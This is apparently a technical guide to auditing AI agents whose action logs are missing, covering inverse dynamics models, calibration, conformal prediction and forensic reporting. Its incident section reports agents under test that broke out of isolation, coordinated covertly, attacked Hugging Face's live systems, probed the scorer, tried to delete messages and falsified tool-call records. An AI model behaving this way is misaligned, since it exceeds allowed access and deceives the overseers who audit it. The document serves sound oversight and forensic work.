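The IDM's test results don't show this. It identifies the right action 99.9% of the time on the old agent's sessions but 70% of the time on the new agent's. Training it on another million of the old agent's sessions would only make its estimate of 0.1% more precise.

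The choice of which cases to audit can cause the same error even if the agent never changes. Suppose half of the customers who receive a credit complain, but only 1% of those who receive a refund do. If the auditor examines only accounts with complaints, 4.8% of the old agent's rises in those accounts are credits, nearly fifty times the IDM's estimate. Audits often start with a complaint, so this error may be common.

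### Inverse dynamics disagreement

Yang and colleagues call the difference between two agents' IDMs *inverse dynamics disagreement*. They measure it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single transition it is

D = Σ over a of p(a | s, s′) × log₂ [p(a | s, s′) / q(a | s, s′)]

In an audit, p is the correct probability for the audited agent, and q is the correct probability for the agent that supplied the training sessions. D is zero only if p and q are equal for every action. The overall disagreement is the average of D over the audited agent's transitions. For the disputed charges, it is 0.3 × log₂(0.3 / 0.001) + 0.7 × log₂(0.7 / 0.999), or about 2.11 bits per rise.

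Yang and colleagues prove that if both agents work in the same environment, then

disagreement = KL divergence of (s, a) − KL divergence of (s, s′)

The divergence of (s, a) measures how much the two agents differ in the states they reach and the actions they take there. The divergence of (s, s′) measures how much their transitions differ. Yang and colleagues use the result to explain why a program that imitates an expert from states alone can do worse than one that also has the expert's actions.

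A state-only log records only transitions, so an auditor who compares the logs of the old and new agents can estimate the divergence of (s, s′) but not that of (s, a). If both agents raise the same balances by the same amounts, their logs match and the divergence of (s, s′) is zero. By the formula, all 2.11 bits of the change in behaviour are then disagreement, which comparing the logs would not reveal.

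The disagreement disappears when only one action can produce each transition. An IDM that is correct for one agent is then correct for the other. The disagreement also disappears if both agents choose in the same proportions among the actions that fit each transition. For example, if a new agent sent twice as many emails but still made 999 refunds for every credit, the old IDM would still be correct about balances.

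The table below gives the probability of a credit for each agent, depending on which fields the copies contain. As in the earlier example, a refund closes the customer's case with probability 0.8 and a credit closes it with probability 0.1.

| What the copies show | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Balance up by 20.00, no other field | 0.1% | 30% |
| Balance up, case closed | 0.01% | 5% |
| Balance up, case still open | 0.4% | 66% |
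| Balance up, last ledger entry is a credit | 100% | 100% |

An IDM trained on the old agent gives the probabilities in the "Old agent" column whichever agent it is used on. A case staying open is evidence for a credit, but the old agent issued credits so rarely that the IDM still gives a credit a probability below 1%. The ledger field identifies the action regardless of the agent's habits.

Yang and colleagues tested the effect in a grid world where an agent could move to a neighbouring square in several ways, such as walking or jumping. They compared an imitation method that learns from the expert's states and actions with one that learns from states alone. The two methods earned the same reward when there was only one way to make each move. As the researchers added more ways, the disagreement grew and the states-only method fell further behind. These results support the theory, but they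 don't provide an error rate for an audit because the experiment measured reward, not the share of actions correctly inferred. An agent with a shell is a difficult case because it can usually make the same change to a file in many ways.

### Correcting for a change of policy

An auditor who knows how the audited agent's habits differ can correct the IDM's answer. Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of odds, which are the probability of a credit divided by the probability of a refund:

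odds given the record = (forward probability for a credit / forward probability for a refund) × odds under the policy

When the case stays open, the ratio of forward probabilities is 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. An auditor who doesn't know the forward probabilities can get this ratio from the IDM by dividing its odds of a credit, about 1 to 222, by the odds in its training sessions, 1 to 999. Multiplying the ratio by the new agent's odds of 30 to 70 gives odds of 1.93, or a probability of 66%, as in the table.

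The auditor may be able to recover the new agent's 30% from the state-only log. If x is the share of credits among the rises, the share of cases that close is 0.8(1 − x) + 0.1x. In a log with 1,000 rises and 590 closed cases, that share is 0.59, so x is 0.3. Allowing for sampling error, the auditor could report that between about 26% and 34% of the rises were forbidden credits.

This needs a field that refunds and credits affect differently, and it assumes that the closing probabilities haven't changed. If support staff stopped closing cases by hand in the same month, the auditor could mistake that for a change in the agent's behavior. The estimate also applies only to the rises as a group, and for any one account with an open case, the probability of a credit is still only 66%.

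Logged sessions from the audited agent itself would avoid most of these assumptions. Yang and colleagues make a related criticism of Torabi and colleagues' imitation method, which trains its IDM on the imitator's own runs. They argue that the correct IDM depends on the policy, so the method can't guarantee an optimal IDM before it has the optimal policy. A company that still has the audited version of its agent can run it with full logging on similar work, although these runs may differ from the unlogged sessions. An agent aware of an audit may prefer actions that leave ambiguous records.

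### Unfamiliar states and tools

When the audited agent's policy differs from the one that produced the training sessions, the IDM has the wrong prior over actions, even for familiar state changes. The agent may also produce state changes unlike any in those sessions, and the IDM may have learned nothing reliable about their causes.

An IDM that chooses from a fixed list of tools can't predict a tool outside it. Suppose the company trains an IDM on changes to single rows and later gives the agent a seventh tool, which transfers money between accounts. The agent moves 20.00 from account 4419 to account 4417. The IDM has to divide its probability among the six old tools, so it may report a refund or a credit on account 4417 with 99% confidence. The row for account 4419 is evidence against that, because its balance fell by 20.00 and none of the six old tools can lower a balance.

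The problem is worse for an agent that can write and run scripts, because each script is in effect a new tool. An IDM that outputs actions as text could name a command that was absent from its training sessions. But its training would have included no examples of what that command does, and the resulting files might resemble those produced by a more familiar command.

Unfamiliar states are harder to notice than unfamiliar tools. Training lowers the network's loss on the states in the logged sessions but doesn't directly constrain its outputs on other states. Even if no customer in those sessions had a negative balance, the IDM may assign 99% probability to an inference about an overdrawn account. A calibration test on ordinary accounts wouldn't show whether such inferences are right 99% of the time.

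The closest measurements come from IDMs that work on images. In the simulated-robot study by Nikulin and colleagues, an IDM was less accurate when the background videos were new to it. Retouching one detail of a Minecraft frame changed the actions that another IDM inferred. These results suggest that an IDM for files or database rows would also lose accuracy in unfamiliar conditions, but they don't show how much.

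An average score can hide the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar states if the test contains few of them. Suppose an IDM is right on 95% of familiar transitions and 50% of unfamiliar ones. If 2% of the transitions in the test are unfamiliar, it scores 94%. If an incident took the agent into systems it had never used, and 60% of its transitions were unfamiliar, the IDM would be right on 68% of all transitions in the incident.

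More varied training data would help with unfamiliar states. The company could run every tool on every kind of account in a test system, including overdrawn and closed accounts that the agent rarely handles. But these tests would use the tools in artificial proportions. If they used refunds and credits equally often, the IDM would learn equal odds for them, and the auditor would need to replace those odds with the agent's.

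### Evidence from a real incident

No published study appears to have scored an IDM on a deployed language-model agent whose action logs the researchers had withheld. The nearest evidence comes from investigations of a real incident, but the investigators had more data than states alone, and their figures don't measure an IDM's accuracy.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. ExploitGym is a benchmark in which agents must exploit specified vulnerabilities in software. The agents were not in customers' hands, but they acted on live systems in ways that OpenAI had not intended.

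OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine the records: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages on an improvised board. About 700 of those agents later took part in the attack.

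#### The surviving directory entries

The board was part of a cache in a store of software packages. Agents posted each message by creating a directory with the message as its name. OpenAI copied the cache on 20 July, and about 1.2 million of the copied entries belonged to the board. These entries are the part of the evidence most like a state-only log, because they are what remained after the agents acted.

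Inferring an action from one of these entries is fairly easy, since its name contains the message and often the sender's chosen name. Counting actions is harder because most entries were fragments of larger files. The investigators combined the 1.2 million entries into just over 70,000 distinct messages and files.

The same cache also shows that a prior from ordinary work can be very misleading. Entries in a package cache normally appear when somebody installs or looks up software, so an IDM trained on ordinary use would probably have predicted one of those actions for a new entry. The copy contained about 18.8 million entries besides the board's. After an initial inspection, Wijk and colleagues thought fewer than 5% of these looked like legitimate use. In a random sample, over 90% seemed to come from agents trying to cheat on security tasks. An AI model selected the sample, so the percentages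 are rough, but the difference from ordinary use is very large.

The directory entries may not be complete either. OpenAI stated that agents had administrator permissions on the system running the package store by 19 July, the day before the copy. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw them succeed, and they think such changes are unlikely to have materially affected the copy. They couldn't rule out that possibility because they had no transcripts from the days just before the copy.

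#### Transcripts and coverage

The investigators also had action logs, about 1,300 transcripts that each contained one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the investigators' third visit, it added an overlapping set of 1,196, chosen by searching for the board's location. The report changed considerably as the data grew, which suggests that conclusions from the first set alone would have been less reliable.

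To estimate how much of the board's activity they had, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts produced well over 95% of the board's activity. But most transcripts lacked some of the agent's actions, partly because the agents' computing environments had reset and erased recent history. Allowing for those gaps, the investigators believe they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

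That 90% measures coverage, not how accurately an IDM would infer the actions without the transcripts. A random sample of 100 also has a margin of error of about six percentage points for a share near 90%. A researcher could still adapt the procedure to test an IDM by giving it only the directory entries, asking which action created each one, and checking its answers against the matching transcripts.

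#### Reconstructed times

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said that recovering an exact time for every action wasn't feasible with the time and computing power available. So the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 tool calls whose exact times OpenAI had retrieved. They describe the method as reasonably well validated and warn that the estimates may contain small errors.

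If 20 randomly sampled checks all succeeded, the error rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The investigators found one event with an estimated time before the board existed. They suspect that the transcript was out of order, the estimate was far off, or they had misclassified the event. A small timing error wouldn't affect an hourly activity graph, but it could reverse the order of two actions a minute apart.

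#### Records that the agents had falsified

In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of at least some tool calls. A search found at least 96 such transcripts and missed others, including one by the agent that founded the board. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise, but they couldn't rule out subtler falsification.

A state record can help expose this. In one of the agents' tests, a command should have created a file and printed a certain output, but the output was false and the file didn't exist. An auditor with only the transcript might have accepted that the command ran, while one with a copy of the disk would have known that it didn't have its normal effect. Falsified records are also a risk for anyone training an IDM, because the network would learn to associate a real change with a command that never ran.

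#### Mistakes by the analysts

The investigators had over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they delegated much of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The investigators expect they missed other errors. About 5% of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the investigators couldn't rule out deliberately misleading analysis, although they noticed none.

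An auditor who asks a language model to infer actions from a long state-only log should expect similar problems. Checking the model's answers would also be harder than it was for Wijk and colleagues, because the auditor would have no transcript to check them against.

#### Actions, actors and motives

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as recovering about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, which it grouped into about 6,280 clusters. The company used logs left on a remote system where the attackers had run code, so it also recovered the actions from an action log rather than inferring them from states.

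In the quoted passage, Hugging Face describes a single agent and believes that its aim was to steal the test solutions. Wijk and colleagues found about 700 agents and concluded that their main aim was to learn how the automated scorer worked. An AI classifier labeled about 60% of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour as primarily trying to understand or reach the scorer, and roughly 30% as primarily trying to find solutions or other agents' transcripts. The researchers say that the two motives were often hard to separate and that they didn't check the classifications in detail, so Hugging Face may have been partly right. Still, the 17,600 recovered actions weren't enough to establish how many agents were acting or what they wanted. A state-only log would usually contain even less evidence about either.

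### Reconstruction from public links

Two months later, another group found much of the agents' work on the public internet. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the agents stored scripts in almost a million shortened web links. Each link contained a fragment of a script and the address of the next link. After finding a dozen of the links in a public scanning service, the investigators collected links from the period of the attack and wrote programs to follow the chains and join the fragments.

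They decoded more than 80,000 scripts and other payloads over about two weeks. The agents had used hundreds of encoding formats, and some payloads were encrypted with keys that appeared only in other chains. Some material remains undecoded.

Like the directory entries, the links are states that survived the actions that created them. But they include the text of the scripts, so the investigators could decode much of what the agents had written rather than infer it from its effects. An auditor with a copy of a changed database row has no such text to decode. A recovered script also doesn't prove that the agent ran it or that it worked.

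Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched ones from its own investigation, which is good independent evidence that they are genuine. The match doesn't show how many others are missing. Dividing the total of 80,000 payloads by Hugging Face's 17,600 actions wouldn't show this either, because one action may involve several payloads and some payloads may never have run.

*further public evidence of the openai huggingface attack* describes a separate reconstruction from payloads that a public repository captured automatically. Its authors caution that their conclusions about who acted and why are more subjective and less well supported than the rest.

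### Signals planted in advance

Nian and colleagues ran controlled experiments on *implicit execution tracing*, the hidden-signal method that attributed 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent without logs. The experiments used teams of four to six agents working in a chain, around a central coordinator or in a branching tree.

The method also recovers where one agent's text ends and the next agent's begins. The recovered passages overlapped the true ones by 81% to 84%, measured as shared length divided by the total length that either covered. The recovered order of agents in the final text scored between 0.91 and 0.95 for similarity to the true order. The method doesn't recover the order in which the agents communicated, which can differ from their order in the text.

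When the researchers removed every agent identifier, attribution accuracy fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, while other methods scored between 0% and 4.2%. These figures measure agent-level accuracy, whereas the 82% to 87% figure is token-level, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

It is also unclear how useful a score of 21.5% to 24.5% is. If the score were the share of passages assigned to the right agent, random guessing among four to six agents would get 17% to 25%. The other methods scored much lower, which suggests that the measure is stricter. Either way, most attributions failed under this condition, so a company that wanted to rely on planted signals would have to test them on text without identifiers.

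## How should a reconstruction be checked and reported?

An auditor should test a reconstruction method on other sessions of the same agent that have action logs, hiding those logs from the method. Published test scores can't replace this test because they come from other agents and environments.

### Testing against hidden logs

Suppose the company has 200 sessions of its account agent with complete action logs as well as copies of the table. The test could go like this:

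1. A colleague takes away the logs, along with anything else that would be missing in the real case, such as transcripts and the agent's memory files.
2. The auditor divides the sessions into three groups, one for training the IDM, one for calibrating its probabilities and one for the final test.
3. The auditor settles every detail of the method, then reconstructs the sessions in the test group.
4. The colleague scores the reconstruction against the hidden logs.

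Each session should go entirely into either the training group or the test group. If transitions from one session were in both, the IDM could score well by recognising a complaint from its training data.

*A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) describes an approach in which examiners calibrate and validate their methods under casework conditions. For the account agent, that means testing the reconstruction method on copies taken ten minutes apart from a live system where clerks and scheduled jobs are also active. Reconstructing actions would be much easier on a quiet test system copied after every call.

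The colleague should score four things separately.

| Part of the action | Score |
|---|---|
| Type | Precision and recall for each tool |
| Arguments | Share of correctly typed actions with the right account and value |
| Order | Share of pairs of actions in the right order |
| Time | Share of actions whose true time falls within the stated interval |

For the session on account 4417, even a perfect reconstruction would have a recall of 60%, because two of the five actions were silent. Recall for silent actions should therefore be reported separately. The method should also be allowed to return "unknown", for example for the order of the status change and the credit, and the colleague should count both the unknown and the wrong answers.

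*Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence* (Casey, 2002) advises that an examiner who has only ten-minute totals of a suspect's network traffic should report that the times are accurate to within ten minutes. The same wording would suit copies of the state taken ten minutes apart.

Casey also shows how leaving out awkward cases can distort an error rate. He compared the clocks of 355 university computers and found five that were more than a year slow. After excluding those five, he calculated a 95% probability that a computer's clock was within about 13 hours of the true time. He calls that result highly suspect, partly because of the exclusion. An auditor who drops sessions that a method couldn't process would have the same problem.

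#### Staging forbidden actions

Ordinary sessions may contain few forbidden actions or none, so the testers have to stage some. Suppose the company again forbids credits for disputed charges. A tester could instruct the agent to post such a credit to a test account, or call the tool directly to post one there. Some of the staged credits should be hard to find. For example, the tester could split one into two smaller amounts or post it in the same interval as a scheduled job's credit.

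If the method finds all 30 staged credits, its true miss rate could still be almost 10% at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to credits like the staged ones, and an agent hiding its actions might do so in a way the testers didn't think of.

#### What the test leaves out

The test covers sessions with surviving logs, and the audited session isn't one of them. This may not matter if its log is missing because a disk filled up. But if the agent deleted the log, the test sessions are ones in which it left the log alone, and the error rate on them may be a poor guide to the error rate on the audited session.

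The auditor can check whether the agent had the same model version, instructions and tools in the audited session as in the tested ones, and whether it worked on the same kinds of account. The report should list any difference as an untested condition. Even if everything visible matches, the agent's usual behavior may have changed, and the IDM's output depends on that behavior.

### Measuring calibration

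The auditor groups the test inferences by stated probability and counts the correct ones in each group to check whether inferences with a stated probability of 90% are right 90% of the time. Suppose 1,000 inferences gave these results.

| Average stated probability | Inferences | Correct | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 56 | 56% |
| 75% | 200 | 142 | 71% |
| 92% | 300 | 255 | 85% |
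| 99% | 400 | 380 | 95% |

A common summary is the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between the stated and observed figures, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ over groups of (n / N) × |observed frequency − average stated probability|

Here n is the number of inferences in a group and N is the total. The result is 4.6 percentage points. The table is more useful than this summary figure, which makes the errors look modest. It shows that the model made 20 mistakes in the 99% group, where it should have made about four, and an auditor is most likely to act on the inferences in that group.

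Rates measured on small groups are imprecise. The 56% in the first row comes from only 100 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 66%. Testing a claim of 99.9% confidence would take several thousand cases, because a perfectly calibrated model would make only about one mistake per thousand at that level.

A well-calibrated model can still be uninformative. In the refund example, an IDM that ignored the case column and always assigned refunds a probability of 60% would be perfectly calibrated. However, its log-likelihood loss would average 0.97 bits, compared with 0.59 bits for an IDM that used the column correctly. The auditor should report both calibration and loss, and check calibration separately for any forbidden action, since poor probabilities for credits can go unnoticed among thousands of routine refunds.

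If the stated probabilities are too high, one simple correction is to divide the network's scores by a constant before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme. The auditor chooses the constant that gives the lowest loss on the calibration group, then checks the result on the test group.

A company could also use log-likelihood loss to compare an auditor's judgement with an IDM's on the same hidden sessions. This loss is a scoring rule, and Biedermann and Kotsoglou (2020), in *Digital evidence exceptionalism?*, point to a large literature on assessing people who assign probabilities, much of which uses such rules.

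### Sets of actions with a chosen error rate

*Conformal prediction* returns a set of actions instead of one, and controls how often the set omits the true action. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method requires no assumptions about the model and minimal ones about the data. It therefore works even with a poorly calibrated IDM, though the sets may be large.

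Let α be the share of omissions that the auditor will accept. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Take n labelled transitions that played no part in training the IDM.
2. Give each one a score of 1 − h(a | s, s′), where a is the true action and h is the IDM's probability for it.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest. Let q be the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number.
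4. For a new transition, return every action with 1 − h(a | s, s′) ≤ q.

With 99 calibration transitions and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.85, the set includes every action with a probability of at least 15%. If the inferred probabilities are 92% for a refund and 8% for a credit, the set contains only the refund. If they are 43% and 57%, it contains both.

The 90% guarantee assumes that nothing distinguishes the new case from the 99 calibration cases, so its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The score has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, so the set contains the true action at least 90% of the time. With too few calibration cases, the position in step 3 is larger than n and the method returns every action. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 cases, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99.

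Unlike the candidate set, a conformal set can omit a possible but unlikely action or include one that couldn't have produced the change. The auditor can safely remove actions that forward testing has ruled out, but should still list the possible actions that the conformal set omits.

The guarantee is also an average over all actions. If forbidden credits make up 1% of the agent's actions, a method could omit every one and still include the true action 90% of the time. The auditor can instead calibrate on staged credits alone. At least 90% of the sets for similar credits would then include a credit, but many sets for ordinary refunds might too.

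#### Why an incident can break the guarantee

The argument about ranks assumes that the calibration and test cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* (2026) identifies this assumption as the central difficulty with systems that change over time, because calibration scores must be representative of scores in deployment.

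Incidents are often unrepresentative because auditors select them when something has gone wrong, and the agent may have had a new model or reached unfamiliar systems. Suppose an IDM is calibrated at α = 0.01 on the agent that made 999 refunds for every forbidden credit. Its prediction sets would contain only "refund" for each rise in balance. For the replacement agent, those sets would omit the true action 30% of the time instead of the intended 1%.

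Some versions of the method are designed for changing conditions. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) mentions one for covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each answer for a given input does not. This version would help if the agent handled more overdrawn accounts than before, but not with the replacement agent, because the probability of a credit given the same two copies has changed. *Safety-Critical Control with Offline-Online Neural Network Inference* (2024) uses an adaptive version that doesn't need exchangeability and guarantees coverage only on average over time. Adaptive methods adjust after each mistake, so they need the true answer soon after each prediction, and an auditor with only copies never gets it.

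#### Applications to actions

Most published work on conformal prediction with actions predicts outcomes from actions. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026), for instance, constructs regions that should contain the next state after a known action. No published study appears to have tested conformal sets for actions inferred from state-only logs.

The closest precedent is a robot controller in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025). The controller predicts whether a short series of actions will make the robot spill a bottle, and switches to a safer controller if the predicted risk exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using only series that had caused spills. If the trajectories are exchangeable, the controller accepts a spill-causing series with probability at most α. An auditor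 who calibrates on staged violations would use the same idea to limit missed violations.

### When violations are rare

Most of a method's flags can be wrong even if it misses few violations. Suppose one transition in 1,000 is a violation, and a method catches 90% of violations but also flags 1% of the other transitions. In 100,000 transitions, it would flag 90 of the 100 violations and 999 other transitions, so about 92% of its flags would be wrong.

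| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other transitions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flags, about 8%, are correct. Violations are more common in a staged test than in the live system, so the auditor should use the test only to measure the miss rate. The auditor should measure the false-flag rate on ordinary sessions, and calculate the share of correct flags using an estimate of how common violations are in the live system.

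For 95% of flags to be correct at the same catch rate, the method could flag no more than about one in 21,000 ordinary transitions. Demonstrating a rate that low with 95% confidence would require testing it on over 60,000 ordinary transitions with no false flags.

It is usually easier to check the flagged cases again. Suppose a second check, such as a search of the payment ledger, also catches 90% of violations and wrongly confirms 1% of other transitions. If its errors are unrelated to the first method's, about 89% of the cases that both flag are real violations. A second IDM trained on the same logs wouldn't give this improvement, because it would probably make many of the same mistakes.

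### Writing up a finding

Readers can't see the assumptions behind a single probability, so a finding should begin with the evidence and the candidate actions. Suppose two copies show that account 4420's balance rose by 20.00 after a disputed charge, and that the customer's case stayed open. Forward testing leaves two candidates, a refund and a forbidden credit. As before, the copies are 4.5 times as probable under a credit as under a refund, because a refund is more likely to close the case. The auditor should also explain how they ruled out a clerk or a scheduled job as the source of the change.

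The next part of the report gives the prior, its source and the result under other plausible priors.

| Source of the prior | Prior for a credit | Probability of a credit given the copies |
|---|---|---|
| Logged sessions of the previous version | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| One credit in 20 reruns of the current version | 5% | 19% |
| Share of cases closed under the current version | 30% | 66% |
| Equal weight to both actions | 50% | 82% |

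The conclusion changes with the prior, so the copies alone don't support a finding that the agent broke the rule. The auditor can also report the break-even prior, which here is 18%. For anyone who thinks the agent used credits less often than that, a refund is more likely. If a ledger entry showed a credit, the conclusion would be the same under all four priors.

The last part is corroboration from records independent of the table, such as the payment processor's. A monthly report generated from the table would not be independent. If the requirement depends on something nobody recorded, such as a supervisor's approval, the auditor cannot reach a verdict on it, however confident they are about the action.

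Dehghantanha and Homayoun suggest grading confidence in each claim by how much access the investigators had. In their hypothetical case of the financial advisory firm, the report assigns high confidence to the cause found inside the model, medium confidence to the path through the firm's own systems, and low confidence to behaviour observed only from outside. They also advise investigators to document what they couldn't access. They haven't yet tested this workflow on real investigations.

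Casey (2025), in *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, warns examiners against both flat statements that somebody did something and vague statements that something "could be" the case. He gives the example of an examiner who reported that there were no communications between two people, but knew only that a search had found none. Likewise, an auditor who can't observe emails shouldn't write "The agent sent no emails", but could write "The copies do not record emails, so they cannot show whether the agent sent any."

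### Likelihood ratios and certainty scales

The 4.5 for account 4420 is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. *Evaluative Assessment of Digital Evidence* (Gruber, 2025) describes the likelihood ratio as a numerical measure of evidential value that the decision-maker multiplies by the prior odds, as in the odds form of Bayes' rule.

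The examiner reports the ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over another, and a court or a manager combines it with everything else they know. Biedermann and Kotsoglou argue that a forensic scientist may rank explanations during an investigation, but at trial should assess only the probability of the findings under each side's account. An internal auditor often has to both assess the evidence and reach the conclusion, so the table of priors belongs in an audit report.

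Some standards allow words in place of numbers. In a post for Communications of the ACM, Casey describes a British standard that pairs a verbal scale with orders of magnitude. He quotes an opinion, from a dispute between the World Anti-Doping Agency and its Russian counterpart, that the traces were "extremely more probable" if somebody had used a secure-erase tool at a particular time than if the competing account were true.

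The main objection to likelihood ratios is that digital examiners rarely have the data to calculate them. Gruber notes that digital forensics uses them only in niche areas, mostly for measurements such as camera noise and phone locations. Graeme Horsman considers any number for "Action A or B" arbitrary when no statistics exist. Biedermann and Kotsoglou quote his argument at length and reply that a probability can express an expert's reasoned degree of belief without frequency data. They add that if an expert can't judge how probable the evidence is under each account, the evidence has no demonstrated value at trial.

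Horsman's objection is weaker for an agent's tools than for most digital evidence, because an auditor with a working copy of the tools can run a refund 1,000 times and count the results. It still applies when the copy is inaccurate or a hypothesis covers many actions. For example, "the agent broke a rule" could mean that it posted a credit, ran a script or made a bulk update, so the probability of the evidence depends on how often the agent would choose each. Readers can also mistake a likelihood ratio of 4.5 for the odds that the agent posted a credit. If the prior probability of a credit is 0.1%, a refund is still over 200 times as probable as a credit after applying that ratio.

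#### Casey's scale

Casey concluded that examiners usually can't calculate the combined uncertainty in a network log, so in 2002 he proposed a scale that instead grades evidence by how hard it is to tamper with and whether independent sources agree.

| Level | Evidence | Casey's wording |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | Contradicts known facts | Erroneous or incorrect |
| C1 | Highly questionable, for example with signs of tampering | Highly uncertain |
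| C2 | One source without protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
| C3 | Harder to tamper with, but insufficient or with unexplained inconsistencies | Possible |
| C4 | Protected, or several independent unprotected sources agree | Probable |
| C5 | Several independent protected sources agree, with small uncertainties | Almost certain |
| C6 | Tamper-proof and unquestionable | Certain |

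The scale needs no statistics, and people without technical training can follow it. It also covers the authenticity of the copies, which is assumed in the ratio of 4.5. If the agent could have edited the backups, they would be much weaker evidence for either action.

Reliable evidence can still be ambiguous, which is a weakness of Casey's certainty scale. If the agent couldn't alter the backups, their copies of account 4420 would rate C4 ("probable"), but they fit both a refund and a credit. Casey wrote in 2002 that the levels apply to data, not conclusions, although words like "probable" make the two easy to confuse. In his 2025 version, examiners grade the evidence in light of each hypothesis. This helps, but the version has no rule for turning two grades into a probability.

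Biedermann and Kotsoglou criticise Horsman's similar verbal scale for mixing the quality of evidence with the truth of a hypothesis and for skipping the inference between them. Their paper isn't about Casey's scale, but the same criticism applies if an auditor uses a C-level as a conclusion about what the agent did.

An auditor can use both a C-level for the copies and a likelihood ratio for the competing actions. *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment* (AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha) proposes a similar combination of Casey's scale and Bayesian reasoning.

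### Records that make later inference easier

A company that can't keep a full action log could add a few fields to its state copies. The most useful fields would split the candidate sets that matter most to its audits.

**Actor identifiers.** A column that records which login last changed each row is useful only if the agent, the clerks and the scheduled jobs each have their own login. Like a last-read time, the column keeps only the latest entry, so a short history of changes would be safer but take more space. The column also shows what individual employees did, so the company should limit who can read it.

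Each row could include a sequence number that rises by one at every change. In the first transition on account 4417, the agent lifted the freeze and the balance rose by 40.00. If the sequence number rose by two, there was one credit of 40.00, and if it rose by three, there were two credits totalling 40.00. This assumes that each call adds one to the sequence number and that nobody else changed the row. Sequence numbers add a few bytes per row, and the only new personal data they record is how often an account changed.

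Numbering log entries also reveals when some are missing. Casey examined a university's network traffic records, which had sequence numbers. In one busy 15-minute period, the system captured 206,760 records and lost 179,520, or 46% of the total. Without the numbers, the loss would have looked like low traffic. He also used the numbers to trace the losses to a device that was unintentionally limiting the log traffic. If each entry also includes a hash of the one before it, edits can be detected too. Nian and colleagues rank these hash chains above simple append-only logs, and signed entries above both.

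**Read records** show when an agent reads an account, which a state-only log does not, but they take more storage than change records. If each record takes 50 bytes, an agent that changes 10,000 rows a day would add about 180 megabytes of change records a year, while one that reads a million rows a day would add about 18 gigabytes of read records. That storage is still cheap, but the records would show whose accounts the agent opened and when, which may be sensitive.

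The company could record reads only for sensitive fields, delete the records after a fixed period, or replace each account number with a hash. The hash should use a secret key that the company stores elsewhere, because anyone could reverse an ordinary hash by hashing every possible account number and looking for a match. Nian and colleagues list selective recording and redaction among the possible ways to reconcile audits with privacy, but don't establish which of them preserve enough detail. The company could check this for its own agent by repeating the hidden-log test with the reduced records.
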